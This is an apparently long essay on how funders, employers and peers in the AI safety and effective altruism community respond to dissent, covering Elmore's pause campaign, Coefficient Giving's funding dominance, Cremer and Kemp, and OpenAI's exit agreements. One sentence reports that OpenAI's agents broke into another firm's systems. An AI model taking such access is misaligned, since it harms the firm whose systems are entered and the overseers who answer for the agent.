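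Readers on LessWrong pressed Carlsmith harder about the money. One asked why he was accepting shares when part of his job might be to say that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed the conflict was real. He decided to take the shares for now because he could donate some of the proceeds and also wanted security, freedom and the means to help his family. He promised to keep the decision under review. An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought the shares affected their own judgement far less than a stable, high-status job and the opinions of the people around them did.

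If that is right, changing employers also changes which opinions are socially risky to express. While Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, he could criticize Anthropic without upsetting the colleagues he saw every day, but the same criticism would be dissent once he worked at Anthropic. He tried to protect himself by agreeing on terms in advance. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about anything else, including AI risk, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He acknowledged that informal pressure could still affect him.

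### What the accused lost and gained

The visible losses are small. Barnett complained on the forum of a personal attack, a false accusation and a hostile atmosphere, but he did not mention losing friends or income. Being called a traitor in front of people with the same principles is unpleasant, and arguing with a dozen of them takes days. Some of his critics will also trust him less. Others thanked him for keeping unpopular arguments in the discussion, and one person who defended the founders disclosed an investment in the company.

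In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). Its backers included Patrick Collison, who had helped to start the progress studies movement. By August Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Google would license the technology and hire some of the staff, while Mechanize would continue to exist. In September IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed the deal and that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August. He now works for the same company as Rohin Shah and Alex Turner, two well-regarded safety researchers.

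Mechanize continued trying to hire from the AI safety field. It has advertised for an engineer to test models for misaligned behaviour at a salary of $500,000, compared with $300,000 to $400,000 for an ordinary software engineer. The higher salary might reflect scarce skills, or the company might have to pay more to attract people whose friends would disapprove.

Carlsmith seems to have kept his standing. His announcement scored 137 points on the EA Forum, and he continued to post there. His next three posts scored between 14 and 27, but they were long and specialized, so the drop is poor evidence that readers had turned against him. *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile on the website of the research group Forethought, lists his new job alongside his earlier work on AI risk.

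Anthropic lost allies and became very rich. It was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, although its value later fell towards $1 trillion. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that the sale had turned many employees with ties to effective altruism into millionaires or billionaires. Some of them have promised to give away much of this money. An employee wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic matches donations from earlier staff three to one, on up to half of their shares, and donations from later staff one to one, on up to a quarter of theirs. Organisations that hope to receive some of this money have a reason to avoid criticising Anthropic harshly.

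All these people had other sources of support. Mechanize's investors and customers did not care what the EA Forum thought, and Carlsmith moved to an employer with hundreds of sympathetic colleagues. A junior researcher who depends on a single grant and a shared house would find the same insult harder to ignore. Making the accusation could also damage the accuser's reputation. Some readers who did not accept Barnett's case for Mechanize still thought worse of Elmore for what she had called him.

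## Members who raise their estimates or call for a halt

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became publicly alarmed about AI in 2023. They came from academic machine learning, where few leading researchers talked about extinction, and not from the safety community. In 2018 they had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. The three had known one another for decades, and LeCun had worked in Hinton's Toronto laboratory in the 1980s.

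### Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues

Hinton used to think that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. By the spring of 2023 he no longer did, partly because copies of a digital model can instantly share whatever one of them learns, which brains cannot do. He was working at Google and did not sign that March's open letter, whose signatories asked labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He resigned before speaking out, explaining that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He was 75 and famous, so he risked little by leaving.

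Bengio did sign the letter. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that he had long held back, playing down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote, and that other people would deal with them in time. ChatGPT convinced him that powerful systems nobody knew how to control were much closer than he had assumed, and he could not bear to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance.

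Bengio calls his earlier attitude motivated reasoning. He had talked himself out of his fear, and nobody needed to threaten him. In Kuran's preference falsification, he would still have felt the fear but hidden it from his colleagues. People in any of these communities could reason as Bengio did if their work depends on a particular view of AI risk.

LeCun agreed that machines would one day surpass people in every domain, but saw no reason why they would want to dominate anyone. In June 2023 he called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". That October he told Max Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. Hinton replied that LeCun gave great weight to his own opinion and very little to those of equally qualified experts. These exchanges were sharp, but they were arguments about AI and its politics, and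 neither Hinton nor Bengio lost his standing because of them.

Both men have since gained influence. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition Transformer covered in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, with $30 million from donors that included Open Philanthropy (Fortune, 2025). LawZero is trying to build an AI that makes honest predictions about the world, has no aims of its own, and could monitor more powerful AI agents. Fortune (2026) observed that most frontier labs have gone in a very different direction. By October 2026 Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, and Bengio had briefed the United Nations Security Council. He and Hinton also joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026).

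Bengio addressed his October letter to researchers he had trained or who had learned from his work. He urged those who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He thinks safety teams cannot slow the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release. But he wrote that he did not judge people who stayed, and that they had real reasons to, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He has an interest in their decision, since he told them that LawZero and similar groups needed more people. He also said he had never been more confident of finding a way to keep AI under human control.

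People who warn about AI risk attract hostility from outside their field. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accounts on X accused former lab employees and other public figures who warn about AI of running a paid campaign to promote left-wing or globalist causes or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups amplified these attacks, though he grants that many well-funded groups also promote the message about AI risk. Attacks from strangers are unpleasant, but they don't take away a person's friends or colleagues.

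The experiences of Hinton and Bengio are a poor guide to what a less famous person would lose by doing the same. Both had earned about as many of Hollander's "idiosyncrasy credits" (standing that lets a member depart from group norms) as a scientist can, and a second community was glad to welcome them. Holly Elmore, who moved in the same direction from inside effective altruism, describes losing much more.

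### Holly Elmore's turn to protest

Elmore organised effective altruists at Harvard, where she earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology, and later worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism. She says she was one of the movement's leaders for a decade. She had heard the arguments about AI risk for most of that time but had not worked on the problem.

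The pause letter and polls showing strong public support for regulating AI changed that. In *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 interview with The Inside View, Elmore recalled that safety advocates had always said they didn't seek public support or government regulation because the public would not understand and politicians would think them crazy. Once the polls suggested otherwise, she assumed her colleagues would want to campaign. Few did, so she founded PauseAI US. She wants an indefinite, worldwide halt to the development of more advanced AI, ideally under an international treaty.

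About 25 people came to her first protest, outside Meta's San Francisco office, against the company's release of language models for anyone to download. Her second was one of seven held around the world before Britain's AI safety summit in late 2023. She told The Inside View that many people in technology find protest embarrassing. They think a small crowd looks weak, and that clever people make money or strike a deal privately instead. Several organisations told her in private that they did not necessarily disagree with her, but that confronting the labs would hurt another group that needed good relations with them. If her account is accurate, a pause had more support in these organisations than outsiders could see.

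Others advised Elmore to wait for a "warning shot", meaning a smaller AI disaster that would rouse the public. She replied that movements that look spontaneous usually have organisers in place before the crisis, and that the first serious accident might kill everyone. She also thought that friendships between the two sides were confusing the public, and asked her interviewer to imagine climate activists and oil executives who went to the same parties and dated one another.

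A protest outside OpenAI in early 2024 led to a painful quarrel between Elmore and one of the protesters. Her press release had mistakenly accused the company of breaking its charter, when it had revised its usage policy. Elmore says she corrected every copy she could find and told the protesters' group chat, but he thought she should have done more. That evening he sent her a draft post that accused her of misleading people and asked for some way to restrain such actions by prominent effective altruists. She wrote the next day that she had sobbed in a bathroom during what should have been a celebration. She took the draft as an attack by her community, but its author had come to her protest and was complaining about accuracy, not punishing her for wanting a pause.

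### What she lost and what she imposes on others

Elmore says that campaigning for a pause forced her to quit her job and later to give up a community that had been like an extended family. She accuses effective altruists of staying away from her protests and then dismissing them as small. The EA Forum's moderators once reprimanded her for how she expressed her anger at other members, in the same week the site featured one of her posts. She spent a lot of time answering questions for the Forum's donation election, in which members vote on how to divide a pot of money. PauseAI US ranked well but won nothing, although some readers of the discussion donated separately. Most of this is her own account, and former colleagues might describe her departure differently.

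She has also imposed social costs on others. She has called people traitors and sellouts, and in a farewell post on the EA Forum she told members that they should be ashamed of their complicity. She wrote that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, though they could still contact her to pass on damaging information or to get help leaving. She also would not go to parties where she had to be nice to them, and would show no respect to members' "compromised friends". In another discussion she wrote that it "should hurt" to work with AI companies.

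Elmore therefore treats social cost as a tool. She argues that if a company may be about to kill everyone, people who stay friendly with its staff help it look respectable, and refusing that friendship is a peaceful way to put pressure on the company. One reader who was inclined to disagree with her overall still thought fear of social consequences was the main reason more members did not openly oppose working at the labs. Someone who had worked at OpenAI replied to an earlier post, saying that the companies had made it "cool to race forward" and that peer pressure affects even people who think they are immune.

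A threat to end a friendship works only on people who value the friendship. An engineer who has never heard of effective altruism is unaffected when Elmore stays away from a party, and the people who are affected mostly share her fears already. One reader, who had donated $30,000 to PauseAI partly because of her earlier posts, told her that writing off people like them was a mistake. In a separate discussion, Elmore accused a man who had criticised her tone of threatening to withdraw his support. Another member replied that the critic had made big personal sacrifices to work on AI risk and had helped with a project supporting grassroots lobbying of Congress.

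Her critics mostly say that they object to her conduct and not to her view, and there is some evidence for this. One of them cited a survey of EA Forum users about what should happen to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do:

| Preferred course | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% |
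| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate in a safe US lab | 5% |

About 60% of those who answered would accept some kind of halt, so supporting one is not a fringe view on the forum. Another reader looked through Elmore's record there. Over the previous two years, her posts on AI had scored well on average, and two comments accusing the movement of being too close to AI companies had scored 51 and 39. A harsher post, which told readers to wake up, ended at 3 points after 60 votes. But the same reader found comments with negative scores that a sharp tone could not reasonably explain, so some voters may have been downvoting her opinions.

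Elmore answered that the forum's casual users were never the problem. In her view, the resistance comes from people in the Bay Area who work directly on AI safety, have friends at the labs and influence who gets funded. The survey provides little evidence about them. Tone and content are also hard to separate, because there is no very pleasant way to tell people that their jobs endanger the world. Still, Bengio asked lab employees to leave and did not condemn those who stayed. Elmore's message is similar, but she adds a personal penalty, and her critics are entitled to object to that.

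Elmore's case also suggests that groups do not always welcome members who take a more extreme version of the shared position. Many people in the safety community rate the danger as high as she does without getting into trouble. She got into trouble over what she wanted people to do about it, which would have required her friends to change jobs or give up useful contacts.

### Careers and the case against an early pause

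For years the safety community responded to dangerous AI mostly with research. robo (2024) called this a big mistake in *robo's Shortform*. Most people who want to stop a dangerous product would ask the government to ban it, but robo recalled that members considered this "gauche". When much of the public turned out to be open to regulation, members were not ready.

A common explanation is that supporting a pause hurt people's careers. A young researcher who worked on a safety approach such as testing models for dangerous abilities could hope for a well-paid job at a lab and the respect of colleagues. The labs had less reason to hire someone who wanted them to stop. PauseAI US, by comparison, had a staff of three and a budget of about $440,000 when Elmore was raising money for 2026. One technical researcher wrote that the policy professionals he met were terrified of mentioning a pause or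 even extinction, and he suspected that people who kept quiet while rising to senior positions would have no credibility once they got there. Elmore finds it convenient that so many safety researchers believe in building a more capable model first and then testing it, because this approach lets the labs keep building.

None of this shows that members misreported their views. Many thought that an early pause would do more harm than good, and they had arguments. In 2022 Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, collected reasons that people had given her for not slowing AI down, so that she could question them. Several of the reasons in AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* hold that fast progress might be safer:

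- Faster work now could make later progress smoother, with fewer sudden jumps.
- Speeding up now might force progress to be slower later on.
- Safety research may be most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, in which case developers should get as close as they can and then stop.

The researcher Carl Shulman gave a related reason for not signing the 2023 letter. He thought a pause would achieve much more later, and that a voluntary one might use up the chance for a later pause. He was more enthusiastic about a binding agreement among the great powers. Elmore says he has since told her that he objected only to unilateral pauses.

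This disagreement depends on whether a pause now would make a later one less likely or more likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a pause lasts six months. If it happens now, it holds back six months of progress. If it happens after AI has made development ten times faster, it holds back what would take five years at today's pace. If the later pause has a 20% chance of happening, waiting for it holds back 12 months of progress on average (20% of 60). Opponents of a pause now are then right if it would use up society's willingness to stop, because it would hold back only 6 months. But if a first pause gave governments practice and raised the chance of a second to 30%, the two together would hold back 24 months on average (6 plus 30% of 60), and pausing now would be better. Elmore takes this second view, arguing that a demand becomes more popular as people get used to hearing it, and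 that nobody can know the perfect moment to stop.

Other members feared that a pause might never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion of a period of reflection lasting perhaps a million years, and Nick Bostrom's calculation that a delay of over 10 million years could be worth it to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Governments might also ban AI outright, much as they have restricted human cloning. More recently, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment drives most of the current progress, that investors are easily frightened, and that a pause would probably bring on a long slump in AI. For wolajacy, a future without superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

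Opinions shifted when circumstances changed, which suggests that members were responding to more than career concerns. According to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), the conventional wisdom until about 2023 was that a global pause had little chance, and members took the idea more seriously once ChatGPT had alerted the public. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity, gave another explanation, that people had come to expect powerful AI sooner, which left less time for technical solutions and made a pause more useful. Someone who thinks such AI is 15 years away could reasonably oppose stopping now.

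Career interests can easily reinforce honest doubts. Bengio was sincere, but he found the reassuring arguments about AI safety easier to believe because he loved his work. A safety researcher with friends at Anthropic might find the case against an early pause convincing for a similar reason, and the case might still be correct. Separating the effect of such interests from honest doubt would require comparing equally informed members who did and did not depend on the labs, using views recorded before public opinion shifted. Nobody seems to have done this.

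### Feeling unsophisticated

Katja Grace returned to the subject four years later, when a halt had far more support. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (10 November 2026), she wrote that she kept running into disagreement when she tried to explain to the general public the harm unchecked AI development could do. The "sophisticated and worldly position" around her seemed to be that the great danger was too much regulation, or regulation that was not exactly right. She thought it was obvious that regulating too little would be vastly worse. Badly designed rules, she wrote, would often just slow AI down by accident, which she did not consider much of a loss.

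She was equally puzzled by the fear that a pause would last forever. She compared it to a person on fire who does not want the flames put out, in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget it. She also disagreed with people who treat the public as a wild god that would be dangerous to wake.

The pressure Grace described was a matter of taste. People seemed worldly if they worried about over-regulation and naive if they simply demanded a stop. She reported no threats, lost friends or lost money. She wrote that the fear of a permanent pause felt so strange to her that she might be missing something. An established researcher can publish such a doubt and ask for an answer, but a newcomer would be more likely to keep quiet, for fear of looking as if they had not done the reading.

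Readers gave Grace's post 398 points, while wolajacy's defence of going ahead got 10. But ten days before Grace's post, Alexander had complained of the opposite pressure in an essay that scored 515. He thinks members should work for a global pause but also prepare for its failure, in which case the most careful companies would use whatever lead they had for last-minute safety research. He reports that older members now scorn this backup plan and that some newer ones think it is an accelerationist plot.

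Two of the community's best-known writers, publishing on the same site within two weeks of each other, each felt that the people around them leaned too far the other way. They may just know different people, since policy professionals talk a lot about over-regulation and campaigners say that every company must stop at once. Hundreds of readers agreed with each writer, so neither was as isolated as they may have felt.

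## How funders respond to dissent

Dissenters can lose funding as well as their colleagues' respect. Most groups in the safety community depend on donations and may have to close if their main donor leaves. It is hard to tell whether funders punish dissent, because they also reject people for ordinary reasons and seldom explain their decisions publicly. It is easier to estimate how much a grantee would lose, which depends largely on who else could fund the work.

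### Where the money comes from

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimated in mid-2026 how much each main funder gives to AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million in 2025, or 72% of the listed funders' total. The shares below are calculated from the bulletin's estimates.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Share |
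|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| All others listed | about 29 | 5% | about 50 | 3% |

These numbers are rough because the bulletin counts some money twice, when funders give to one another, and omits grants that Coefficient Giving has not made public. Its forecast for 2026 is probably too high. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, puts the organisation's giving to all causes that year at $2 billion. About half of that is going to global health charities, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That leaves about $1 billion for AI, farm animals and everything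 else. If AI safety received $700 million of it, Coefficient Giving's share would be 47%.

Coefficient Giving's influence extends beyond its own grants. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that it advises more than 20 other donors on AI safety. It also acknowledges that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money, and asks other donors to correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by Coefficient Giving staff, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, but that most of this money has to wait for "a tiny number" of advisers to find and check projects.

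### Why nobody needs to make a threat

In Kuran's model, people say what they think if the satisfaction of doing so outweighs the expected loss, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by the loss it would bring. When one funder dominates a field, the loss grows even if the chance of punishment does not. Suppose the director of a small research group would get 3 units of satisfaction from publishing a criticism, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a funder will take offence and leave. If that funder pays a fifth of the budget, the loss might be 10 units, so the expected loss is 1 and the director publishes. If the funder pays four-fifths, the group would have to close, a loss of perhaps 50 units. The expected loss is then 5, so the director keeps quiet. The funder behaves the same way in both cases, and in the second it may never learn that the director had a criticism.

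In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, recalls strategy meetings at which grantees asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He writes that one programme officer's uncertain judgement can practically decide whether a grantee survives, because often no other funder could take over most of its budget. His anecdote does not show whether anyone dropped a plan, and any charity will wonder what its donors think. Lewars also declares an interest, since new donors looking for alternatives to Coefficient Giving might hire him.

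Having more funders would help dissenters only if those funders decided independently. If each of three funders has a 30% chance of rejecting a sceptical group for its opinions, the chance that all three reject it is 2.7% if they decide independently, but 30% if they all follow the same adviser. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. That makes the organisation less dependent on Good Ventures, but grantees still have to persuade the same staff.

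Having several independent funders also makes it easier for a bad idea to get funded. If each of three funders independently has a 20% chance of backing a harmful project, there is a 49% chance that at least one will. Lewars takes this objection seriously, particularly in AI safety, where a well-meant project could do great damage. He argues that the risk justifies having a handful of large, professional funders who compare notes, rather than only one.

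### Money from Anthropic

Anthropic's staff and investors may soon have far more to give than the field's current funders. All seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) cites a Forbes estimate that each held about 1.8% of the company. By that estimate, their pledges would cover about a tenth of the company, or $38 billion at Anthropic's February valuation. At a valuation of $1 trillion, they would be worth about $100 billion, if new share issues have not shrunk the founders' stakes much. The pledges are not legally binding.

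In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic itself promises 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a fund it wholly owns. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to non-profits or give money directly to particular groups of people, but may not use the shares for lobbying or political giving. If the company were valued at $1 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $50 billion. After Anthropic went public, KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that non-profits were preparing to expand.

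Much of this money will probably go to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria prevention. But 1% of the founders' pledges and the company's fund would be about $1.5 billion, nearly as much as the bulletin's forecast of total giving by safety funders in 2026.

Two of the field's established donors also have money in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz's early stake was expected to be worth billions. He had also been a non-voting observer on the company's board. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was another early investor. Still, Moskovitz has said publicly that he worries Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control, and Tallinn's priorities for his fund include speed limits on AI, committees that could veto its development, and off-switches. Coefficient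 Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

Donors can shape a field without meaning to. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's employees share friends, sources of information, advisers and a financial interest in the company, so many of them will independently favour similar projects. The essay concedes that some may support the company's critics, just as employees of drug companies give to groups that criticise the drug industry. It also notes that governments and foundations outside effective altruism have begun to fund safety work, which gives critics other sources of funding to apply to.

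Transformer expected most of the benefit to go to groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible, such as those that test its models, and little to PauseAI, MIRI or Evitable, another campaign group. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has pointed out that its employees could become major donors to the organisations best placed to review its safety claims. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, while Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. METR's rule protects its judgement, but a group without other donors could hardly afford to adopt it.

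The Next Web adds that if AI shares fall, there will be less money for checking on the companies just when the case for doing so is stronger. Critics funded by those shares would therefore reduce their own funding if they persuaded investors that a company was reckless. No single critic is likely to move the price much, so this is probably a weaker influence than loyalty to a particular donor.

### Cremer and Kemp's critique

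The best-known complaint about funders and dissent in this field predates Anthropic's wealth. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, early-career researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, published a critique of existential risk research. They argued that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method and relied too heavily on what they called the techno-utopian approach, a combination of longtermism (giving great weight to future generations), utilitarianism and transhumanism. They said they agreed with parts of all three but wanted a wider range of views and more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take.

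Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that "Democratising Risk" was the most emotionally draining paper she or her co-author, Luke Kemp, had written. They had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to publish it, whether it would upset the people it criticised, and whether funders would refuse to fund them and their institutions. More than 20 people reviewed drafts, and Cremer and Kemp chose about half of them because they expected them to be sceptical. The published version was the 28th draft.

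Many reviewers from the movement argued with the paper on its merits and improved it. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of poor scholarship or bad intentions, or replied that the community was already diverse and that no techno-utopian approach existed, or at least that none dominated the field. According to Cremer, some who said the community welcomed criticism then tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars told Cremer and Kemp privately that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified.

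She did not report that any funder had threatened them or withdrawn a grant. They did lose friends and mentors, but colleagues imposed those losses, partly because of how they thought a funder might react. Colleagues have a reason to behave this way even if they think the risk is small. Suppose one of 20 people at an institute wants to publish a critique and would get 5 units of satisfaction from it. If there is a 2% chance that the main funder leaves as a result, and each of the 20 would then lose 30 units, the author's expected loss is only 0.6, so the author wants to publish. The other 19 face a combined expected loss of 11.4 and get little in return, so they may press the author to stop. This can happen even when the funder would have welcomed the paper and knows nothing about the dispute.

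The reviewers' account is mostly missing. Some may have sincerely thought the paper was bad and mentioned funding as a friendly warning. Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism, but people who know a set of ideas well are also more likely to notice when a critic has misdescribed them. However, several people privately thanked the authors for "standing in the firing line", and some who agreed with them asked not to be named, so at least a few people were hiding their opinions.

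William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied after skimming the post and the paper. He said it pained him that people had discouraged the authors and that they had needed to worry about funding. He offered funding or other help to anyone who wanted to write serious criticism of effective altruism or longtermism, and promised to try to consider suggestions by the end of January. Readers praised the reply, and organisations in the movement later offered prizes for criticism. His reply suggests that the senior scholars may have misjudged at least one influential person. But it came after publication, when the authors had already lost friends, and he could not speak for every grantmaker.

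Kemp and Cremer both continued to publish. Kemp led a widely discussed 2022 paper on catastrophic climate change, and his book on the collapse of societies, *Goliath's Curse*, came out in 2025. Cremer criticised the movement again in Vox in 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. The critique did not end either career, but they may have lost opportunities because of it that a list of publications would not show, such as invitations they never received or grants they decided not to apply for.

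### The MisAnthropic Statement

The same fear came up five years later, this time over criticism of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The three-sentence statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good". An introduction explains that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

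The charge about weakened pledges refers mainly to the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three Fields Medal winners, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance serves the greater good.

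Hendrycks has also asserted that safety groups agreed with the statement in private but feared losing relationships or funding. He named no group and described no withdrawn grant. No group seems to have publicly confirmed or denied this. Anthropic's general reply to its critics, that it remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre, does not address what other organisations fear.

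The list of signers fits his claim, but also other explanations. The leaders of MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and several other safety groups signed on the first day. They include the heads of all three organisations that Transformer had named in March as unlikely to receive much of Anthropic's money. People with little to lose may find it easier to sign. But these groups had little to lose because they disagree most strongly with Anthropic's strategy, and that disagreement could also explain why their leaders signed.

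The heads of METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI were not among the signers displayed at the launch. Redwood, which studies how to control AI systems that might resist, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its chief scientist later spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, investigating how the company's agents had broken into another firm's systems. Groups that do such work need access to AI companies, so they might avoid signing a campaign against any of those companies even if their funding were guaranteed. Others may think that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, or may not want to appear alongside accelerationists.

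Hendrycks's organisation gathered the signatures, so he was well placed to hear from groups that agreed privately but did not sign. He also had an interest in reporting private agreement, because it makes the coalition look larger than its list of names. His account is believable, and Cremer's correspondents had told her much the same. It is evidence that some groups expected to lose something by signing, but not that a funder would have penalised them.

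### When a refusal is a punishment

Refusing to fund a dissenter is a punishment only if the funder would have supported equally good work by someone who agreed with the funder. A donor who believes street protests are useless has no duty to pay for them. However, a donor who wants accurate forecasts of AI has no good reason to drop a careful forecaster for being less worried than expected.

A grantmaker's staff may disagree with a donor's refusal to fund a group. Coefficient Giving says that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to support, such as some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. It recommends these projects to other donors. It also says that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. A group that achieves this can survive a refusal, whatever the reason.

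The clearest case of a withdrawal came in June 2024, when Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would stop funding a few areas that together had received less than 5% of its grants. These areas included some rationalist projects, and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, lost one of its largest funders. In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz explained that grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation, as well as costing him money.

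That concern was about association, not about anyone's estimate of AI risk. Moskovitz and the staff of Lightcone all think AI could be catastrophic. But concern about association can be hard to distinguish from disagreement, because a donor who wants to avoid embarrassment will tend to avoid people with unpopular opinions. One test is whether the donor also drops embarrassing groups that agree with it and keeps funding groups that disagree but attract little attention. Whatever the motive, the grantee loses the same money, and other grantees may decide to be careful about what they say and whom they invite.

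The break was not complete. In 2026 Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, announced a fund called Lightcone Commons, which expects to give away $20 million that year. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Moskovitz among its first donors, along with Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund.

Funders have also supported people they disagreed with. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 while publishing strong reservations about its research, and it gave MIRI several million dollars more over the next few years. Epoch AI's director had said he was growing more sceptical of the risks of AI, and three people from Epoch launched Mechanize in April 2025. Coefficient Giving still presented Epoch as one of its successes that October. The funder valued the work of both grantees, so these cases do not show how it would treat a dissenter whose work it found less useful.

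Holly Elmore has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of not funding PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving's personal and financial connections to Anthropic make it reasonable to ask whether she is right. But Coefficient Giving might also have turned her down because it doubts that protests work or dislikes how she treats people who work at the labs, and she has not produced evidence that rules out these explanations. Her accusation did reach a wide audience through Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The article disclosed that connection and mentioned Coefficient Giving's outsized influence on the AI safety research agenda.

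## How employers respond to staff who speak out

An employer can stop paying for a dissenter's work, as a funder can, but it also controls the dissenter's contract, shares and access to AI models. Most American frontier labs are based in California, where employment is normally "at will", meaning a company can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid.

At these companies, shares can matter more than salary. They usually *vest*, or become the employee's own, in instalments over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. A private company can also decide who may join a *tender offer*, an organised sale of staff shares for cash, so employees may need the company's goodwill to sell even their vested shares.

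Milder responses are harder for outsiders to see. A manager can take a critic off a project or give a team less computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, complained that it had been short of computing power when he resigned in May 2024. He also said that safety had "taken a backseat", as Fortune (2024) reported. This is weak evidence of punishment, because a company that cares more about products than safety would treat such a team the same way whether or not its leader complained. Outsiders also have difficulty seeing what is said in references. Large companies often confirm only a former employee's dates and job title, but in a small field the next employer can ask around.

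### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. The promise lasted for life, and signers could not reveal that it existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who disclosed the terms in Vox that month, reported that people who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. In at least two cases, departing employees had seven days to decide whether to sign. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which would have left them with shares they could not sell.

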